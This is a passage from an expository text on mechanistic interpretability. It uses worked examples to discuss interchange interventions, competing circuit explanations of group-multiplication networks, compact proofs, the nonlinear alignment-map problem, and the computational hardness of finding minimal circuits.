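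Random inputs are also a slow way to choose between two rules that rarely differ. If the rules give different answers on 1% of inputs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 random inputs will include none of those cases. A single input chosen from that 1% is enough to tell the rules apart. For the arcsine shortcut, one such input would be the integral with 205 in place of 204. Quirke and Barez used the same strategy when they predicted that their addition network would fail on long chains of carries.

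However, a researcher can choose inputs that separate rival rules only if somebody has thought of those rules. No input can separate rules that give the same answer everywhere.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to find "a OR b" and "a AND b", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to find "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a", and answer 1 if either is true.

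| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give the right answer on all four possible inputs. A tiny network with two hidden units can do the same. The first unit outputs 1 if a + b > 0.5, and the second outputs 1 if a + b > 1.5. The network outputs 1 if the first unit's output minus the second's is above 0.5. The units compute OR and AND, so the network follows the OR/AND rule, but you can't tell this from its outputs alone.

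An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the recovered rule. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of a hidden unit. Then they run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that unit with the recorded value. They make the same swap in the proposed rule, using the variable that the unit supposedly holds, and compare the rule's answer with the network's.

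Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the researcher swaps the first unit. If this unit holds "a OR b", its value stays 1, and "a AND b" is also still 1, so the output should be 0. If the unit holds "a AND NOT b", its value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should be 1. The network outputs 0, so it doesn't use the second rule, at least not with that variable in that unit.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such swaps:

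IIA = share of (base, source) pairs for which the network and the rule give the same answer after the swap.

Geiger and colleagues proposed this measure, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the experiments described below. The OR/AND rule matches the tiny network on all 16 pairs. The other rule matches it on 10 (62.5%), and does no better if we assign either of its variables to either of the hidden units. The 62.5% overstates the match, because in four of the 16 pairs the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. On the 12 real swaps, this rule matches the network only six times.

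The integration-by-parts experiment proposed earlier is also an interchange intervention. The base is x cos x, the source is x eˣ, and the variable is the leftover integral.

### What 90% agreement means

Real tests rarely give 100%, and it is easy to overestimate what a slightly lower score is worth. Suppose a rule matches the network on 90% of single steps. To integrate x¹⁰ cos x by parts, one has to apply the rule ten times, each time lowering the power of x by one. If the errors are independent, the rule matches on all ten steps with probability

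0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

To match on 90% of ten-step chains, it would have to match on about 99% of single steps.

Errors are usually not independent, so agreement on whole chains can be far from 35%. It could be as high as 90% if all the mismatches fall in the same chains, or zero if every chain contains one. A rule that is wrong whenever the network has to divide two constants would fail on every chain with such a division and might never fail on the others. Knowing where a rule fails is therefore more useful than knowing how often. Huang and colleagues applied their 90% requirement for a decompiled program to complete answers, so errors did not build up within an answer, but errors would build up if someone used the program as one step in a longer calculation.

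A score also depends on how researchers remove the parts of the network that a proposed circuit leaves out. In the XOR network, setting the OR unit to zero makes every answer 0, which is right for two of the four inputs. Setting it to its average, 0.75, leaves three answers right, which makes the unit seem less important even though the network is the same. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, mention the usual criticism that zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a unit may never take that value when the rest of the network is running normally. Researchers often use averages or values from other inputs instead, but then they have to choose which ones.

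### Two accounts of group multiplication

In one well-studied case, two teams examined the same kind of network and recovered different rules. The network's task was group multiplication, which includes modular addition. A group is a collection of things that can be combined in pairs, with one that changes nothing and a way to undo each of them. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement x⋆y that has the same effect as doing both in sequence. The order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

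The networks had one hidden layer and no attention. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues argued that they use representation theory, which replaces each rearrangement g with a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. According to this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them to get ρ(x⋆y), and gives every candidate answer z the score

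trace of ρ(x⋆y⋆z⁻¹),

where z⁻¹ undoes z and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If z is correct, it undoes x⋆y completely, and the trace is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock algorithm's score.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the networks use cosets instead. In S₅, a typical coset is the set of all rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4, which contains 24 of the 120 rearrangements. Each neuron has one such set and stays close to zero if the correct answer belongs to it. Otherwise, the neuron may activate, which raises the scores of the answers outside the set.

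In idealised versions, the two accounts give the same scores apart from a constant. The idealised representation account uses the 5×5 matrices that shuffle a list of five entries. The trace then counts the objects that stay in place, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for a wrong one. The idealised coset account has one neuron for each of the 25 sets of answers that put a given object in a given place. The correct answer belongs to five of these sets, so the other 20 neurons activate, and each gives one point to every answer outside its set. The correct answer gets 20 points. A wrong answer that puts three objects in the right places belongs to two of the 20 sets, so it gets 18. The coset score is always the trace plus 15, so comparing outputs could not decide between these two idealised rules.

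Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that both teams had missed. For S₅, the simplest case involves five evenly spaced vectors on a sphere in four dimensions. The 4×4 matrix of any rearrangement shuffles these five vectors among themselves. Each neuron belongs to a pair of them, b and b′, and together the neurons give the answer z the score

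−Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) × max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs and a is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. The matrices are those of the representation account. The cosets appear because b·ρ(x)a can take only five values, one for each vector that b can be shuffled into, so it is the same for every x in a coset.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights fit their description if and only if they have both of the properties that the earlier teams had found, so both teams had described single neurons correctly. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other, although the two look equally complicated. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members for the common representation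 and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A better explanation of the weights might still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into mathematical proofs. They used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had applied earlier in 2024 to small networks that find the largest of four numbers.

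Trying all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of rearrangements proves exactly how accurate a network is on S₅, but it requires no understanding of the network. Someone who does understand it should be able to check fewer pairs. For instance, if the network treats many inputs in the same way, it is enough to check one of them. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote programs, called verifiers, that take the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, though a false explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

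A verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates a minimum for the correct answer's lead over every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates a maximum for how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

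Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the deviations can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also answer correctly, and the verifier has proved this without running the network on that input. If they could reduce it by 6, the verifier can't guarantee a correct answer, even if the network gives one.

The record of the verifier's calculation is a mathematical proof whose length is proportional to the running time. A proof is compact if it takes less time than trying every input. In the account by Wu and colleagues, the scores depend only on the combination x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, so the idealised network gives the correct answer the same lead on every input, and running it once is enough to find that lead. With m neurons and a group of size n, verification time grows with m × n², compared with m × n³ for trying every input.

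The table shows the average guaranteed accuracy for 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| Account by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% |
| The same, for the 55 networks that fit the account on inspection | 91.7% |

The proofs based on Wu and colleagues' own account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks got one near 100% (at least 95% for 45 of them) and the other half got 0%. When Wu and colleagues examined the second group, they found that many of these networks deviated from the account. In some, the vector a was not the same for all neurons. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The failed proofs showed that the account explains only about half of the 100 networks,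 although all of them solve the task.

The result doesn't settle the dispute as cleanly as the table suggests. Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the representation account, which left open how the neurons multiply the matrices. The 0% for cosets doesn't prove the coset account false, because that account leaves many weights undetermined and the verifier has to assume the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues also translated their rivals' account into a verifier themselves, and they concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high one is strong evidence for it.

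Interventions can appear to support a rule that the network doesn't use. Stander and colleagues used a series of interventions to support the coset account. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew that the coset account could not hold, the results also appeared to support it. An intervention that fails can be strong evidence against a rule, but before treating a success as support, researchers should check whether the same intervention also succeeds on a network that doesn't follow the rule.

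Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger networks because the real network has to stay close to an idealised one, and small deviations can grow from layer to layer. On S₅, the alternative to the verifier is to check every input, which takes about two seconds. Nobody could check every input of the integration network, so a compact proof would be much more valuable there, but it would require an explanation far more precise than any that exists. Even then, the proof could not establish a higher accuracy than the network has, which is far from perfect even on some simple functions.

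### Several circuits in one network

There may be no single right description to find, although we have assumed one so far. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of connections that is responsible for a particular behaviour. This definition does not imply that each behaviour has only one circuit.

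The XOR network can be changed to show this. Add two hidden units that compute "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a", and let the network answer 1 if

OR − AND + (a AND NOT b) + (b AND NOT a) > 0.5.

The sum is 2 when the answer is 1 and 0 otherwise. If we delete the two new units, the sum is 1 or 0, and every answer is still correct. The same happens if we delete the two old ones. Each pair is a circuit that can do the task alone, and each follows a different rule. A researcher who found only one pair would have a readable rule that gets every answer right, but would miss the other rule the network uses.

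Under interchange interventions on the whole network, the network matches neither rule perfectly. It matches the first rule on 14 of 16 input pairs when we swap the OR unit, and the second rule on 13 of 16 when we swap the "a AND NOT b" unit. The mismatches occur because each pair of units can make up for changes in the other, so the correct description of this network has to include both rules.

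Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is a general problem. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of that result, researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network, whether they isolate a circuit and then interpret it or start from an algorithm and search for a part of the network that could carry it out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly warns that a single behaviour of a language model can yield several distinct circuits, depending on how researchers analyse it.

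This doesn't show that a typical trained network has many equally good rules. Several descriptions can be true at once if they describe the network at different levels of detail, as the competing accounts of modular addition partly do. The redundancy in the XOR example was added by hand, and weight decay tends to remove parts that a network doesn't need. Stricter tests also eliminate candidates. In the example, two rules passed the deletion test, but neither passed the interchange test as a complete rule. Still, when a rule passes a test, many others might pass it too, so researchers should look for them before calling it the network's rule.

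### When the alignment map does the work

In the XOR network, each variable has its own hidden unit. In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers need an alignment map φ that rewrites the activation vector h in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. To swap the variable, they apply φ to the activations of the base and the source, copy those coordinates from the source to the base, and convert the result back with the inverse map φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns φ by running many swaps and adjusting φ until the network's answers match those of the proposed algorithm.

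Usually φ is linear, which amounts to rotating the coordinates. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function, and proved that the test then becomes meaningless: every algorithm that solves the task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as formulas and sentences can.
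2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some activation vector.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The reason is that the map can solve the problem itself, which is roughly why powerful probes are unreliable. Suppose someone claims that a network integrates x² cos x by parts. Because no information is lost, φ can identify the problem from the activation vector, compute the leftover integrand, and place it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the answer the algorithm would give and output an activation vector that makes the network produce it, so the test succeeds whatever the network does.

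The second and third assumptions are the most open to question. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

Their experiments show that training can also find such maps. In one task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned with models of every size, and it aligned perfectly with models whose weights were still random.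 On a simpler task about comparing vectors, an untrained network with the most complex map scored over 80%.

One of two good replies is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after training, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's own accuracy. A sensible test should behave this way, but the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also be performing some of the computation. The restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues read the evidence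 on language models as less favourable to linearity. The circles in the modular addition network fit the assumption, since each lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate.

The other reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear maps failed, apparently because they had learned how to handle particular names rather than where the network stores the order. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

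The theorem therefore has little bearing on a trained network in which a simple map, found on some inputs, correctly predicts the effects of swaps on very different inputs. But it does make a high IIA hard to interpret unless researchers also report the map's complexity and its score on an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

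### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit that everyone would accept, finding it may take too long. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, subsets of neurons, and a search through all of them would never finish. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether some clever method could avoid this search. One of the problems they studied is:

Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), if one exists.

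Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit that matches a network's behavior is NP-hard, as are many variants of the problem. Computer scientists believe that every method for solving such problems takes impractically long on some inputs. The problem remains hard even when the network has few layers, and many of the hard variants remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The difficulty also depends on whether the circuit must match the network on known inputs or on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why some circuits seem faithful when researchers test them but fail elsewhere.

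More modest goals are achievable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that behaviour, though other neurons may be superfluous. A simple procedure finds one for a single input by deleting neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one deleted. This takes at most one run per neuron. But the circuit may be nearly as large as the network, which makes it a poor starting point for a readable rule.

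These worst-case results show that no method can be fast on every network, assuming NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as computer scientists generally believe. They don't show that the networks people train are among the difficult ones, and training might well produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst case as a starting point because so little is known about what makes real networks easy or hard, and they point to experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits. Their proofs also concern multilayer perceptrons, which are only one component of a transformer.

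In practice, researchers use fast methods that don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to add provable guarantees to automatic circuit discovery.

Checking a circuit can be far easier than finding it. A single run shows whether a proposed circuit gives the network's answer on one input, but showing that it does so on every input requires trying them all or finding a proof.
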